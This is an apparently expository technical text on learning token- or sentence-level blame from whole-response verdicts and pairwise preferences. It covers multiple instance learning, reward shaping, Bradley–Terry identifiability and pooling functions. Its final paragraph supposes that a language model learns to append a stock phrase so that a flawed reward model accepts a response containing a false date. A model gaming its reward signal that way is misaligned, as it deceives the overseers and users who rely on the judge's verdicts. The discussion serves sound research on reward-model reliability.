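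Labels that indicate whether two instances belong to the same class leave another ambiguity, because swapping the class names does not change the labels. A learner could sort tokens perfectly into two groups without identifying which group is faulty. The same limit applies to comparisons among three instances, which indicate whether the first is more similar to the second than to the third.

Sometimes those comparisons provide even less information. In one counterexample, three classes have probabilities 1/3 − w, 1/3 and 1/3 + w for every instance. The chance that the first instance shares a class with the second but not with the third is 2/9 for every value of w, so w can't be recovered from any number of comparisons.

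### When one instance sets the number

A judge might instead rate a response's harmfulness from 0 to 10 according to its worst sentence. Multiple instance regression, which Ray and Page introduced in 2001, covers labels like this. The bag's label is the value of one "primary" instance, and nobody tells the learner which instance that is:

Y(B) = f(x_p), for one unknown instance x_p in B.

Chauhan, Saket and colleagues (2024) proved in *Generalization and Learnability in Multiple Instance Regression* that if bags are independent random draws, a function with low error on the sampled bags very probably has low error on the underlying instances too. But finding a linear function whose error is below a certain constant is NP-hard, even when each bag has only two instances and some linear function fits every label exactly.

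That is a worst case. In *Learning Algorithms for Multiple Instance Regression*, Gupta and Saket (2025) gave an efficient algorithm for linear functions when the instances have independent, normally distributed features and the primary instance is chosen uniformly at random from the bag. The expected label is then the average value in the bag, which makes the problem close to the previous one. For more general functions, including neural networks, their guarantee covers only a scaled version of the true function, which would preserve the ratio between two scores but not their size.

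The uniform choice poorly describes a judge who looks for the worst sentence, since that judge picks the primary instance for its value. The result shows that hidden primary instances are not always an obstacle, but it doesn't cover the harmfulness rating.

### A test for known rules

When instances have labels such as faulty and harmless, a simple test shows whether a known rule permits recovery. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, consider bags of exactly M instances, all drawn independently from one distribution. If the rule gives the same label to a bag of only faulty instances and a bag of only harmless ones, recovery can fail completely.

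To see why, suppose the data contain only one instance, repeated M times in every bag. Under a rule that fails the test, the bag's label would be the same whether the instance was faulty or harmless, so a learner couldn't determine which it is from any amount of data. Wang and colleagues also prove that if the rule passes and the class of possible classifiers isn't too flexible, a learner can recover the instance labels from enough bags, whatever the distribution of instances.

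The max rule passes, as does any threshold that a bag of M instances can reach, but the range rule may fail. For example, if the judge accepts five-sentence responses only when they contain between one and three hedges, it rejects both a response with no hedges and one with five, so the rule fails.

Passing doesn't guarantee that a small number of bags is enough for recovery. In the general bound, the number of bags grows in proportion to 4^(M−1)/ε^M for two kinds of instance, where ε is the error allowed on instances. With M = 5 and ε = 0.05 that factor is about 820 million, and with M = 200 it is about 10^380. If the judge reports the number of faults instead of a verdict, the corresponding factor is only 1/ε, or 20, because changing one instance's label always changes the count, while under the max rule a second fault doesn't change the verdict. The larger figures are upper limits for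 the worst distribution, but they suggest that asking judges for a count could greatly reduce the number of bags needed.

### Faults that no single token carries

Parity is the clearest example of a rule that can't be reproduced by adding up fixed token scores and rejecting responses above a cut-off. Suppose a judge rejects a response if a quotation mark is left open. A response with one mark is rejected, one with two is accepted and one with three is rejected. Each mark adds the same amount to the total, so the total can cross the cut-off only once, but the judgment changes with every added mark.

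Knowing that the rule is parity may not be enough to recover the instance labels. With two instances per bag, the label shows only whether exactly one of them is positive, and swapping every positive and negative leaves it unchanged. Wang and colleagues point out that a classifier can then predict every bag correctly and be wrong about every instance. With an odd number of instances, the swap does change the label, so parity passes their test. In the example with a, b, c and d, a parity rule would even allow d to be the only faulty token. Even if a learner identified the right tokens, it would find the quotation marks without showing which one was missing its partner.

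Contradictions cause a different problem. Take four sentences from a made-up story, so that none is false by itself:

1. Mara has no siblings.
2. Mara's sister phoned.
3. The shop stayed shut all day.
4. At noon the shop sold its last loaf.

A judge who checks only for consistency accepts a response made up of sentences 1 and 3 and another made up of 2 and 4, but rejects 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. Each pair of responses uses all four sentences once, so if each sentence had a fixed score, the accepted pair and the rejected pair would have the same combined total. But if the judge rejects responses that score at or above a cut-off, the rejected pair must have the larger total. So no fixed scores can reproduce these judgments, whether the judge adds or averages them.

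One remedy is to use pairs of sentences as instances. The "at least one" rule then works again, and the blame falls on the pair. But a response of 20 sentences has 190 pairs, and some contradictions arise only from three sentences together. Foulds and Frank also describe methods that turn a bag into a graph whose links join similar instances. The graph records relations between sentences, but its links don't show which sentences contradict each other, because contradictory sentences may be very similar or have few words in common.

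When a response is rejected for an omission, none of its tokens is at fault. Suppose the judge requires any answer about the Berlin Wall to mention the press conference, so it accepts "The Wall fell on 9 November 1989 after a press conference." and rejects "The Wall fell on 9 November 1989." Every token of the rejected answer also appears in the accepted one. Under the max rule, acceptance means that none of these tokens is bad, so none of them can explain the rejection.

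A rule with signed scores can fit both verdicts. Foulds and Frank describe one that adds the instances' scores to a constant b and gives the positive label when the total is at least zero. If b is 1, "press" scores −2 and every other token scores 0, the accepted answer totals −1 and the rejected one totals 1. The token scores correctly give credit for mentioning the press conference, but the blame for leaving it out comes from b, which doesn't belong to any token.

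### Scores that depend on what came before

One reply to these cases is to let a token's score change with its history. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, do this for software agents that move around and act in simulated environments. Their bag is one run of an agent, their instances are its steps, and the label is the total reward for the run. With x_t for step t and h_t for a hidden memory of everything up to that step, their model is

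G = Σ R(x_t, h_t), where h_t = δ(h_{t−1}, x_t).

The function δ updates the memory and R gives the reward. The learner sees only the steps and the total G, so it has to learn both functions. For text, the memory could record that a quotation mark is open or that Mara has no siblings. For an omission, it could record that the response hasn't mentioned the press conference yet, and the penalty would fall on the marker that ends the response. The memory can also represent a judge's biases, such as giving extra weight to the best or most recent moments.

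Early and colleagues tested this on five tasks with labels from known formulas, so they could check the reward at every step. In the Key task, an agent earns reward in a treasure zone only if it has already collected a key from another zone. This resembles an omission, because a step that would otherwise be fine can earn nothing if the agent doesn't have the key. In the Timer task, the agent loses a point for each step in the treasure zone during the first 50 steps and gains a point for each one after that.

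They compared a model without memory to three that used an LSTM, a neural network that carries a memory from one step to the next. The simplest LSTM model predicted only the total, and the researchers then calculated each step's reward from the change in its prediction at that step. The other two predicted a reward for every step and added them up. One of these also had direct access to the current step, so its memory had less to store.

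| Model | Timer: total | Timer: steps | Key: total | Key: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 130.8 | 0.217 | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| LSTM, total only | 3.151 | 101.8 | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| LSTM, summed rewards | 7.313 | 0.263 | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| LSTM, summed rewards and direct access | 0.605 | 0.073 | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The numbers are mean squared errors on new runs, and they show that a model can be right about the bag and wrong about the instances. On Timer, the model that predicted only the total was far better at totals than the model without memory, but its error on step rewards was hundreds of times larger. On Key, it predicted totals best of the four models, but its error on step rewards was about ten times that of the last model.

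A smaller test used a rule similar to parity. Pressing a switch flipped a hidden state, which decided whether the values in the bag counted towards the total. The model without memory failed, as expected, and the two models that summed rewards did better than the one that predicted only totals.

The last model in the table also tolerated wrong labels fairly well. Its errors usually stayed below those of the memoryless model with clean labels until the researchers had swapped at least 30% of the labels between runs. But swapped labels are a crude substitute for human judgment. Early and colleagues used no human labels, and each label was an exact total, which is much more informative than a verdict or a preference. They also limited the memory to two numbers because they knew two would be enough for each task.

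That limit may have mattered, because the formula for G doesn't determine the rewards by itself. If φ is any function of the memory that is zero at the start and end of a response, adding φ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1}) to the reward at each step leaves every total unchanged, because the added terms sum to zero. A model with enough memory could therefore give every word a score of zero, assign the whole judgment to the end marker and still predict every label perfectly.

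## What comparisons between two responses can reveal

The methods so far start from a label on each response, such as a verdict, a count or a total. Much of the data for training language models instead records which of two responses a labeller preferred. Suppose the chosen response contains one false date and the rejected one contains three. The labeller was right to prefer the chosen response, but it is not a negative bag, so the preference doesn't show that any of its tokens are free of error. A learner that used the chosen response to rule out faulty tokens would wrongly rule out the false date.

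Comparisons give weaker evidence because the preferred response can also contain a fault. Suppose each response independently has probability p of containing a made-up statistic. The labeller always prefers a response without one and flips a coin when both responses have one or neither does. A response with a made-up statistic then loses with probability 1 − p/2, which is 95% when p is 10% but only 55% when p is 90%. A harmless token unrelated to the fault appears in the losing response half the time, so the two kinds of token still differ in how often they appear in losing responses, but the difference shrinks as the fault becomes more common.

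If a labeller cares only whether a response contains any fault and may declare a tie, the winner of every untied comparison must be free of faults. This is not guaranteed if the labeller has to pick a winner, since both responses may contain faults, or if the labeller counts faults, since the winner may only have fewer.

### One total, many sets of token scores

To get from comparisons to tokens, researchers usually assume that a response's score is the sum of its tokens' scores:

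R(y) = Σ r(prefix, token), taken over all tokens in y.

*DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan et al., 2024) puts this sum into the Bradley–Terry formula, so the probability of choosing one response over another depends on the difference between their totals.

A three-token response whose token scores sum to 2 should beat a response whose scores sum to 0 with probability σ(2), or 0.88. This probability is the same whether the three tokens score (2, 0, 0), (0, 0, 2) or (5, −4, 1). The three sets credit the tokens differently, and only the last marks the middle token as a bad mistake.

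The same trick works on every response at once. Write s₀ for the prompt, s_t for the prefix after t tokens, and s_T for the finished response. Choose any function Φ that gives a number to each prefix, with Φ = 0 at the prompt and at every finished response. Then define new scores

r′(s_{t−1}, y_t) = r(s_{t−1}, y_t) + Φ(s_t) − Φ(s_{t−1}).

When we add up the new scores, the Φs in the middle cancel, as they did in the models with memory. This leaves the original total plus Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), which is zero. Since the totals don't change, neither does the probability that one response is preferred to another. In the example, setting Φ to 3 after the first token and −1 after the second changes the scores from (2, 0, 0) to (5, −4, 1).

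Every change to the token rewards that preserves all the response totals has this form. If r and r′ give every response the same total, let Φ at each prefix be the sum of r′ − r over the tokens so far. Each prefix determines which tokens are in the sum, so Φ has exactly one value there. That value is zero at the prompt because there are no tokens yet, and zero at the end of the response because the totals match. A response of T tokens therefore leaves T − 1 values of Φ free. This holds for any number of comparisons, even if the labellers make no mistakes.

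Reinforcement learning researchers call this change potential-based shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999 and showed that it preserves the best policies, so it may do no harm in training even where it makes token scores useless for finding faults. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved that if labellers follow the Bradley–Terry formula, unlimited comparisons between whole runs of an agent determine the rewards up to shaping, except the rewards for steps the agent can never reach. Their version lets Φ start at any constant, because adding the same amount to both totals doesn't affect the comparison. When every comparison stays within one prompt, each prompt can have its own constant. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also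 allows rescaling, and shows that shaping combined with multiplication by a positive number corresponds exactly to stretching and shifting the totals.

Shaping can turn one kind of blame into another. If a response scores 1 when a checker accepts it and 0 otherwise, we can put the whole score on the last token. Or we can give each token the change it makes in the chance of acceptance. In the response that dates the fall of the Wall to 1987, that change is −0.10 for "on", −0.75 for "7" and −0.05 for everything after "7". The second method lowers every total by the chance of acceptance at the prompt, which cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. *TIS-DPO* (2024) derives the general case. If the checker rejects responses only for errors, we can also put −1 on the first wrong token and 0 everywhere else. All three methods predict the same choices, so we can't tell from comparisons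 whether a token's score measures its error or its effect on what follows.

*Se-DPO* (2026), a token-weighting method for direct preference optimization (DPO, which trains a model on preferences without a separate reward model), acknowledges that token scores are not unique under shaping. It adopts a convention that always gives the same scores for a given pair of models, and it justifies that choice by its training results. However, another convention would be just as consistent with the labels.

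One way to rule out shaping is to compare fragments. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons between arbitrary fragments of a run, including a single step against an empty fragment, are enough. A fragment can start and stop in the middle of a run, where Φ need not be zero, so shaping would change its total. For text, though, a labeller would have to compare writing "7" after "9 November 198" with writing nothing, and ignore whatever might come next. People probably couldn't do this reliably.

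### Giving each token a fixed score

The freedom in the proof comes from letting a token's score depend on the whole prefix. The bluntest remedy is to forbid that and give each token type v one score, w_v, wherever it occurs. If n_v(A) is the number of times v occurs in response A, then

log-odds that A beats B = Σ w_v · (n_v(A) − n_v(B)), taken over all token types v.

Preferences now depend only on differences between token counts. Statisticians arrange such differences in a design matrix, with a row for each comparison and a column for each unknown score. Here is a small one for five token types:

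| Comparison | a | b | c | d | e | First response wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a c" against "b c" | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 73% |
| "a b" against "a c" | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 73% |
| "d e" against "a c" | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 12% |

Winning 73% of the time corresponds to log-odds of 1, and winning 12% to log-odds of −2. With enough labellers to make these percentages exact, the rows become three equations:

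- w_a − w_b = 1
- w_b − w_c = 1
- w_d + w_e − w_a − w_c = −2

Tokens that both responses share cancel out, so comparing "a c" with "b c" gives no information about c, however often labellers repeat the comparison. The marker that ends a response always cancels out, since each response has exactly one.

If we set w_c to 0, the equations give w_b = 1, w_a = 2 and w_d + w_e = 0, but we could have chosen another value for w_c. The two responses in each comparison have the same length, so adding any constant to all five scores changes both totals equally. Subtracting 1.5 from every score, for example, changes b's score from 1 to -0.5, which turns b from a merit into a fault. Comparisons between responses of equal length can therefore rank a, b and c, but they can't show which tokens are merits and which are faults.

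Comparing responses of unequal length fixes the constant. If "a" and "a c" each win half the time, w_c must be 0, because their counts differ only in c. This relies on the convention, which Zhong and colleagues state explicitly, that the empty space after a short response scores zero. A familiar bias can also shift the constant. If labellers prefer longer answers whatever they contain, each extra token adds a little to the response's score. This has exactly the same effect as raising every token's score by a constant, so no comparison can separate the two.

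Like "West" and "Berlin" earlier, d and e always occur together, so the data determine only their sum. Asking labellers to compare "a d" with "a e" separates them. With that comparison and the one between responses of unequal length, there are five independent equations for five unknowns, so every score is determined.

Both gaps in the original table come from shaping that the restriction still allows. Adding a constant k to every token's score is the same as setting Φ to k times the number of tokens so far, which ends at the same value for all responses of the same length. Moving credit from e to d is the same as setting Φ to a multiple of the difference between the number of d's and the number of e's so far, which returns to zero whenever the two occur equally often. Any other shaping would make some token score differently in different places, which the restriction forbids.

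However, "7" now gets the same score in 1987 and in 1997, so we have made the scores identifiable partly by ruling out the fault we wanted to find.

### What linear reward theory estimates

There is a middle way between one score per token and a free choice at every prefix. Describe each token in its context by a list of m features, φ(prefix, token), and assume its score is a weighted sum of them:

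r(prefix, token) = θ · φ(prefix, token).

We know the features but not the weights θ. Fixed token scores are the special case with one feature per token type. A richer feature list could include whether a token completes a year that contradicts an encyclopedia.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) worked out what preferences determine under this assumption in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. Their features for a language model come from its internal state, with the last layer removed. For comparison i, let x_i be the features of one response minus those of the other, and let θ* be the true weights. They show that the weights θ̂ that make the labels most likely satisfy, with probability at least 1 − δ,

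√( (1/n) Σ ((θ̂ − θ*) · x_i)² ) ≤ C · √( (m + log(1/δ)) / n ),

where n is the number of comparisons. They prove this for features of whole responses and then give a similar bound for features summed over steps.

The left side is the typical error in the predicted score gap between two responses, averaged over the pairs that labellers compared. It can be small even when the weights are wrong. Suppose the estimated weights in the original table are too high by 3 for d and too low by 3 for e. Multiplying that error by any of the three rows gives zero, so the bound holds even though both weights are badly wrong. More comparisons of the same kind shrink the right side but do not reduce this error.

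(The constant C hides another difficulty. It grows with the largest possible gap between responses, because lopsided contests say little about size. A gap of 10 predicts a win rate of 99.995%, and a gap of 12 predicts 99.9994%.)

To make the weights unique, Zhu and colleagues assume that they sum to zero. In the table, this would set w_c to −0.6 if the weights of d and e still have the sum that the equations require after the shift, so c would count as a fault only because of the convention. The assumption fixes the common constant but not the individual weights of d and e.

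In an example from Zhu and colleagues, one response has features (1, 1) and another has (1, 0). The shared feature cancels, so comparisons determine only the second weight. We can learn exactly how much better the first response is without learning whether either is good. Zhu and colleagues handle this by subtracting a common reference from all features, which leaves the choice between responses unchanged.

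When each response has its own score, comparisons determine the scores up to one constant if chains of comparisons link all the responses, a classical condition given in *ResponseRank* (2025). If labellers compare poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, each group has a separate constant. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces the identifiability theory to Ford's work in 1957. According to that paper, the classical theory doesn't carry over directly to a reward model, where one network scores every prompt and response. Comparing responses to different prompts would add links, and Zhu and colleagues note that their results extend to such comparisons.

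Zhong and colleagues make the same linear assumption at the level of tokens in the theory behind their method, Reinforced Token Optimization. They subtract a penalty from each token's estimated score, and the penalty is larger for features that the comparisons cover poorly. They guarantee that the trained model's overall reward falls short of the best model's by at most about twice the average penalty on the tokens the best model would write. For token d in the original table, 70% of its feature vector's squared length lies in directions the three comparisons don't cover. However many labellers repeat those comparisons, the token's penalty therefore never falls below ρ√(0.7/λ), where ρ and λ are settings of the method. The version they trained takes its token scores from DPO instead.

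Ignoring poor coverage can lead a model to choose bad responses. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses in which a model that uses the most likely weights falls short of the best response by at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparisons above one. With a penalty like the one above, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In their simulations, with 10 to 500 comparisons, the weights converged by the measure in the bound but still led to poor choices.

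Rich features bring back the original problem. Suppose some combination of the features equals Φ(s_t) − Φ(s_{t−1}) at every token, where Φ is zero at the start and end of every response. This combination sums to zero over any finished response, so it vanishes from every x_i, and no comparison of whole responses can cover it. The internal state of a large model could easily contain such combinations, since it is meant to summarise the prefix.

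Where coverage is possible, choosing the comparisons deliberately helps. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking about the pair whose feature difference the existing data cover least, which in the table is "a d" against "a e". *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) builds a training method around this idea and also analyzes how scoring individual tokens affects the model's accumulated shortfall. When each of H positions can have its own weights, the lower bound on the shortfall is H times larger than with one score per response, and the upper bound for the method is H^1.5 times larger. For 200 tokens, those factors are 200 and about 2,800. Part of the increase is due only to scale, because the total of H token scores can be H times as large as a single response score.

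Relying on the model's own samples for variety may not be enough. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) analyse a version of DPO that keeps collecting preferences on the model's latest responses. They describe a case with two possible responses, where the starting model hardly ever writes the better one. There is a fixed chance that the method never gets near the best result in up to ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds, where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. At β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds.

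### When the choice formula is wrong

All of this assumes the Bradley–Terry formula. The function that turns a score gap into a probability is called the link, and Kallus (2025) warns in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* that a wrong link can bias the inferred rewards.

Suppose each false date lowers a response's score by 2 points, but labellers choose at random 10% of the time. A clean response then beats one with a single false date 84.3% of the time and one with two false dates 93.4% of the time. Converting these win rates into score gaps without accounting for the random choices gives 1.68 and 2.65 points. The first false date therefore seems to lower the score by 1.68 points and the second by only 0.97, although labellers who were paying attention penalised both equally.

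In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) explain that fitting a model in such cases gives the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones in Kullback–Leibler divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. The estimate therefore depends on which responses are compared and how often, even when the labellers behave identically. If we use the same penalty for every false date, its estimate is 1.68 when the responses in every comparison differ by one false date, 1.32 when they differ by two, and 1.53 when each pair of the three responses is compared equally often.

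The random presses can be detected because they make the apparent gaps inconsistent. A response with one false date also beats a response with two 84.3% of the time, for another apparent gap of 1.68. Two such steps should add up to 3.36, but the direct comparison gives 2.65. Kallus uses the requirement that gaps add up to avoid needing a known link. Suppose a distortion m turns each apparent gap into the true one. If labellers compare three responses in all pairs, and the gaps u and v vary enough, m has to satisfy m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v). If m is increasing, it must then multiply by a constant. This determines the scores up to a positive scale and a shift for each prompt, which is enough to find the best model within a fixed distance of the starting one. It isn't enough to assign blame in absolute terms, and the scores are for whole responses rather than tokens.

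Labellers who never make mistakes provide less information about how far apart two responses' scores are. Skalse and colleagues point out that errors following the Bradley–Terry model reveal the size of this gap, because people err more often when it is small. A perfect labeller always rejects the response with the false date, whether the date lowers its score by 2 points or 200.

Preference labels can also come from the source of the responses instead of a labeller. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two generators, the Bradley–Terry formula holds exactly, and a response's score is the logarithm of how many times more likely the "good" generator is to write it than the other generator. For example, a developer might use a strong model for the chosen responses and a weak one for the rejected responses. If the strong model writes "the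 Berlin Wall" twice as often as the weak one in the same context, the phrase adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the score, while "the Wall" is blamed because it is typical of the weak model.

### When labellers disagree

Fitting one set of scores to many people adds a problem that no choice of link function can fix. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total and always choose the response without a sentence about the grant, while the rest always choose the response with it. Bradley–Terry training gives that sentence a score of log(0.2/0.8), or −1.39. The score depends only on how often users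 choose each response, so it would be the same even if the sentence determined whether the other 20% could afford college.

More generally, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, the average share of comparisons each response would win against the alternatives. This ranking can differ from one based on average benefit to users. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) adds that the result holds in the limit of unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible reward model, which real training only approximates. Recovering average benefit requires knowing how strong each person's preferences are, and *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a proof that this is impossible if each user makes only one comparison.

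Differences in labellers' instructions can cause the same problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a data set in which some labellers judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. A sentence that declines to help with a dangerous request is a fault when judged for helpfulness and a merit when judged for harmlessness, but it gets a single score once the labels are pooled.

Even a 50-50 split is ambiguous. Suppose two responses differ only in the word "perhaps" and each wins half the time, so the word's score is 0. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that at least three situations would produce this result. The labellers may all be choosing at random, they may have no preference but be required to pick, or half may firmly dislike the word while half firmly like it. In the first two cases, no labeller blames "perhaps".

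Asking the same people twice identifies lasting disagreement. In all three cases, two different labellers disagree half the time. A labeller with a firm view always repeats their earlier answer, while the others change theirs half the time. Offering a "neither" option then distinguishes random choosers from people with no preference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that these two additions together determine the average preference, the lasting disagreement and the share of "neither" answers. Their experiments use only simulated data built to match the theory.

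By default, reward models don't reliably reflect disagreement between labellers. A model that matched the vote shares would predict a small reward gap between two responses when labellers were split. But *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models predicted similar gaps whether labellers agreed or not, even after training on every labeller's choice. A token that labellers disagree about can therefore get a large share of blame that about half of them would reject.

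Comparisons can refute a restriction on token scores, as the mismatch between 3.36 and 2.65 refuted the combination of additive penalties and the Bradley–Terry link. But they can't confirm the token scores that a restriction produces, because whenever a restricted model fits every comparison, a reshaped version with freer scores fits exactly as well. The reason for blaming "7" instead of "on" therefore has to come from the restriction. Under a sum, identifying token blame requires varied data as well as a restriction, because no restriction on the form of the scores would have separated d from e without a response that contained only one of them.

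## How pooling functions assign blame

A neural network trained on response labels also needs a restriction on its token scores. Part of that restriction comes from the pooling function, the formula that combines the instances into one prediction for the bag. The pooling function also determines where the gradient goes, and therefore which instances receive blame for a rejection.

Suppose a judge rejects a response of three sentences. Sentence A contains a false date, while B and C are harmless. The network turns each sentence i into a list of features hᵢ, and a classifier p turns features into a probability of fault. Some pooling functions also use attention weights aᵢ, which are positive and sum to 1. A small extra network gives each sentence a number uᵢ, and

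aᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σ exp(uⱼ).

Suppose each sentence has a single feature, with value 2 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C, and p is the function σ. Judged separately, the sentences have fault probabilities of 0.88, 0.50 and 0.27. Suppose also that the attention weights are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, so most of the attention is on B, the wrong sentence, as can easily happen early in training.

The loss is −log of the bag's predicted fault probability. In the table, "push" is how strongly gradient descent raises each sentence's feature.

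| Pooling | Bag prediction | Value | Push on A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | max p(hᵢ) | 0.88 | 0.12, 0, 0 |
| Mean | (1/n) Σ p(hᵢ) | 0.55 | 0.06, 0.15, 0.12 |
| Embedding | p((1/n) Σ hᵢ) | 0.58 | 0.14, 0.14, 0.14 |
| Attention | p(Σ aᵢhᵢ) | 0.57 | 0.09, 0.30, 0.04 |
| Additive | Σ p(aᵢhᵢ) | 0.52 | 0.03, 0.11, 0.02 |
| Conjunctive | Σ aᵢ p(hᵢ) | 0.55 | 0.04, 0.32, 0.04 |

(The additive value divides the sum by three, because three probabilities can add up to more than 1.)

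Max pooling blames only A, but that is because A already looked worst. If B had started with the highest feature, B would have received the whole push. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* warns that giving all the credit to one instance can make training unstable, and a softmax-weighted sum of the predictions is a gentler alternative. Mean pooling pushes hardest on B because σ is steepest at 0.5, so the most uncertain sentence gets the most blame. Embedding pooling treats all three alike, much as REINFORCE gives every token the same coefficient. (A variant takes the maximum of each feature separately, which can combine one feature from A with another from B.)

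The last three functions push hardest on B because it has the most attention. But the gradient also changes the attention. Under attention pooling, the push on the numbers uᵢ is 0.14 for A, −0.09 for B and −0.06 for C, so attention moves towards A even as B's feature rises fastest. Du, Mao and colleagues (2025) derive the general rule in *Rethinking Multiple-Instance Learning from Feature Space to Probability Space*. The update moves attention towards instances whose predicted class agrees with the bag's label better than the bag's prediction does. Attention therefore reinforces the classifier's current predictions, so if A had started with the lowest feature, attention would have moved away from it.

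The functions also differ in how they use accepted responses in training. Under the standard assumption, an accepted response contains no faulty sentences. Max pooling is consistent with this because the maximum fault probability is low only if every sentence's probability is low. A weighted average can be low even when a sentence with little weight still has a high fault probability.

### What "learnable for instances" means

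Jang and Kwon (2024), in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, try to settle in theory which pooling functions can identify instances. They assume that an algorithm is PAC learnable for bags and ask when it must also be learnable for instances. Write R for expected error and "inf" for the lowest value any available rule achieves. Their condition for independent instances is

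inf R(bag) = Σ inf Rᵢ,

and in the general case, where instances may depend on each other, it is

inf R(bag) = Σ αᵢ inf Rᵢ, with weights αᵢ that sum to 1.

This leads to a more practical requirement: the prediction for an instance must not depend on anything outside that instance. Additive pooling violates it. Sentence A has a fault probability of 0.88 by itself, but additive pooling multiplies A's feature by 0.2 before predicting and gets 0.60, which would change if B or C changed. Attention pooling fails for the same reason, and embedding pooling fails because it makes its only prediction after merging the features. Max and mean pooling meet the requirement when instances are independent but fail in the general case because they have no weights. Conjunctive pooling meets it in both cases because it leaves A's prediction at 0.88 and applies the weight afterwards.

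To test this, Jang and Kwon built bags of ten handwritten digits. A bag had label 1 if it contained both a 3 and a 5, label 2 if it contained a 1 but no 7, label 3 if it contained both a 1 and a 7, and label 0 otherwise. Attention pooling had an AUC of 0.95 on bags and 0.73 on digits. TransMIL, which uses a transformer to relate the instances to each other, had an AUC of 0.96 on bags and 0.54 on digits. Additive pooling had 0.92 on bags and 0.81 on digits, and its digit AUC rose when the researchers made the attention weights more even. Conjunctive pooling had 0.95 on both.

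The theorems promise less than this result suggests. The error they bound for an instance is

Rᵢ = E[ℓ(fᵢ(xᵢ), y)],

where fᵢ is the prediction, ℓ is the loss and y is the label of the bag. The best rule by this measure is the one that best predicts the bag's label from a single instance, which is also the aim of label copying. In the earlier example with 200 independent tokens, the rule with the fewest errors would flag every token, because the judge rejects most responses. It would be optimal under this definition and wrong about 99% of the tokens.

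The proofs don't close this gap. The proof for max and mean pooling starts with the loss on the bag's label, then replaces it with a sum of losses on the instances' own labels, which is the step it needed to prove. The proof for conjunctive pooling assumes that the loss of a weighted average equals the weighted average of the losses, but with log loss and the three sentences above, the first is 0.59 and the second is 0.64.

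Conjunctive pooling can also produce token predictions that are completely wrong. A token with almost no attention has almost no effect on the bag prediction, so the bag labels barely constrain that token's own prediction. A model could give "the" a fault probability of 1 and next to no attention, and still label every response correctly. Max pooling rules this out because accepted responses also contain "the", and one token with a fault probability of 1 would make the whole response count as faulty. If the classifier is a weighted sum of features and σ is applied only after pooling, attention and conjunctive pooling give identical predictions for every bag, so they fit any set of bag labels equally well.

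The digit experiment is better evidence for conjunctive pooling than the theorems are. However, it is an odd test of blame, because a 1 counts towards label 2 or label 3 depending on whether the bag has a 7, and this can't be predicted from the digit alone.

*LadderMIL* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) shows that meeting the requirement guarantees little in practice. Its method copies the bag's label onto the 5% to 20% of instances with the most attention and trains the attention network to predict it. The paper proves that the method is learnable for instances, because each prediction uses only the instance's own features. On bags made from patches of bowel tissue, the method classified every bag correctly but had an AUC of only 0.60 on patches. That was still a large improvement on the attention model it started from, which had an AUC of 0.997 on bags and 0.34 on patches, the latter worse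 than guessing. The same proof applies to CAMELYON16, a set of lymph node slides, but there the method did far better, with an AUC of 0.95 on slides and 0.94 on patches.

### Learning from what is missing

Label 2 in the digit experiment requires a digit to be absent, which the standard assumption doesn't allow. Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, tested whether popular models obey this assumption by using planted data as unit tests.

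In the basic test, every instance is a list of 16 numbers. Most instances are background noise centred on zero. Each positive bag also has one to four true positives, whose numbers are either shifted upwards or more spread out. During training, every negative bag contains a decoy, an instance with all its numbers near −10, and no positive bag does. A model can therefore classify every training bag correctly either by finding the true positives or, more easily, by calling a bag positive whenever the decoy is missing. At test time, the decoy moves to the positive bags. This doesn't affect a model that follows the standard assumption, because adding an instance can't make a positive bag negative under that assumption.

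Four of the five prominent deep models in the test (attention pooling, TransMIL, a graph network and the embedding method MI-Net) had an AUC of 1.000 in training and 0.000 on the test bags. They had learned the decoy so thoroughly that they ranked every positive test bag below every negative one. The fifth, a Hopfield network, never learned the training data, so its failure is little evidence of how it handles absence. Two less popular models passed with a test AUC of 1.000: mi-Net, which takes the maximum of its instance predictions, and CausalMIL, which infers a label for each instance.

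The same thing could happen with text. Suppose every accepted response in the training data ends with "I hope this helps" and no rejected one does. A model could learn to reject responses that lack the line, and a language model trained on its scores could then add the line to get a response with a false date accepted. Raff and Holt point out that attackers similarly evade spam and malware filters by adding harmless content.

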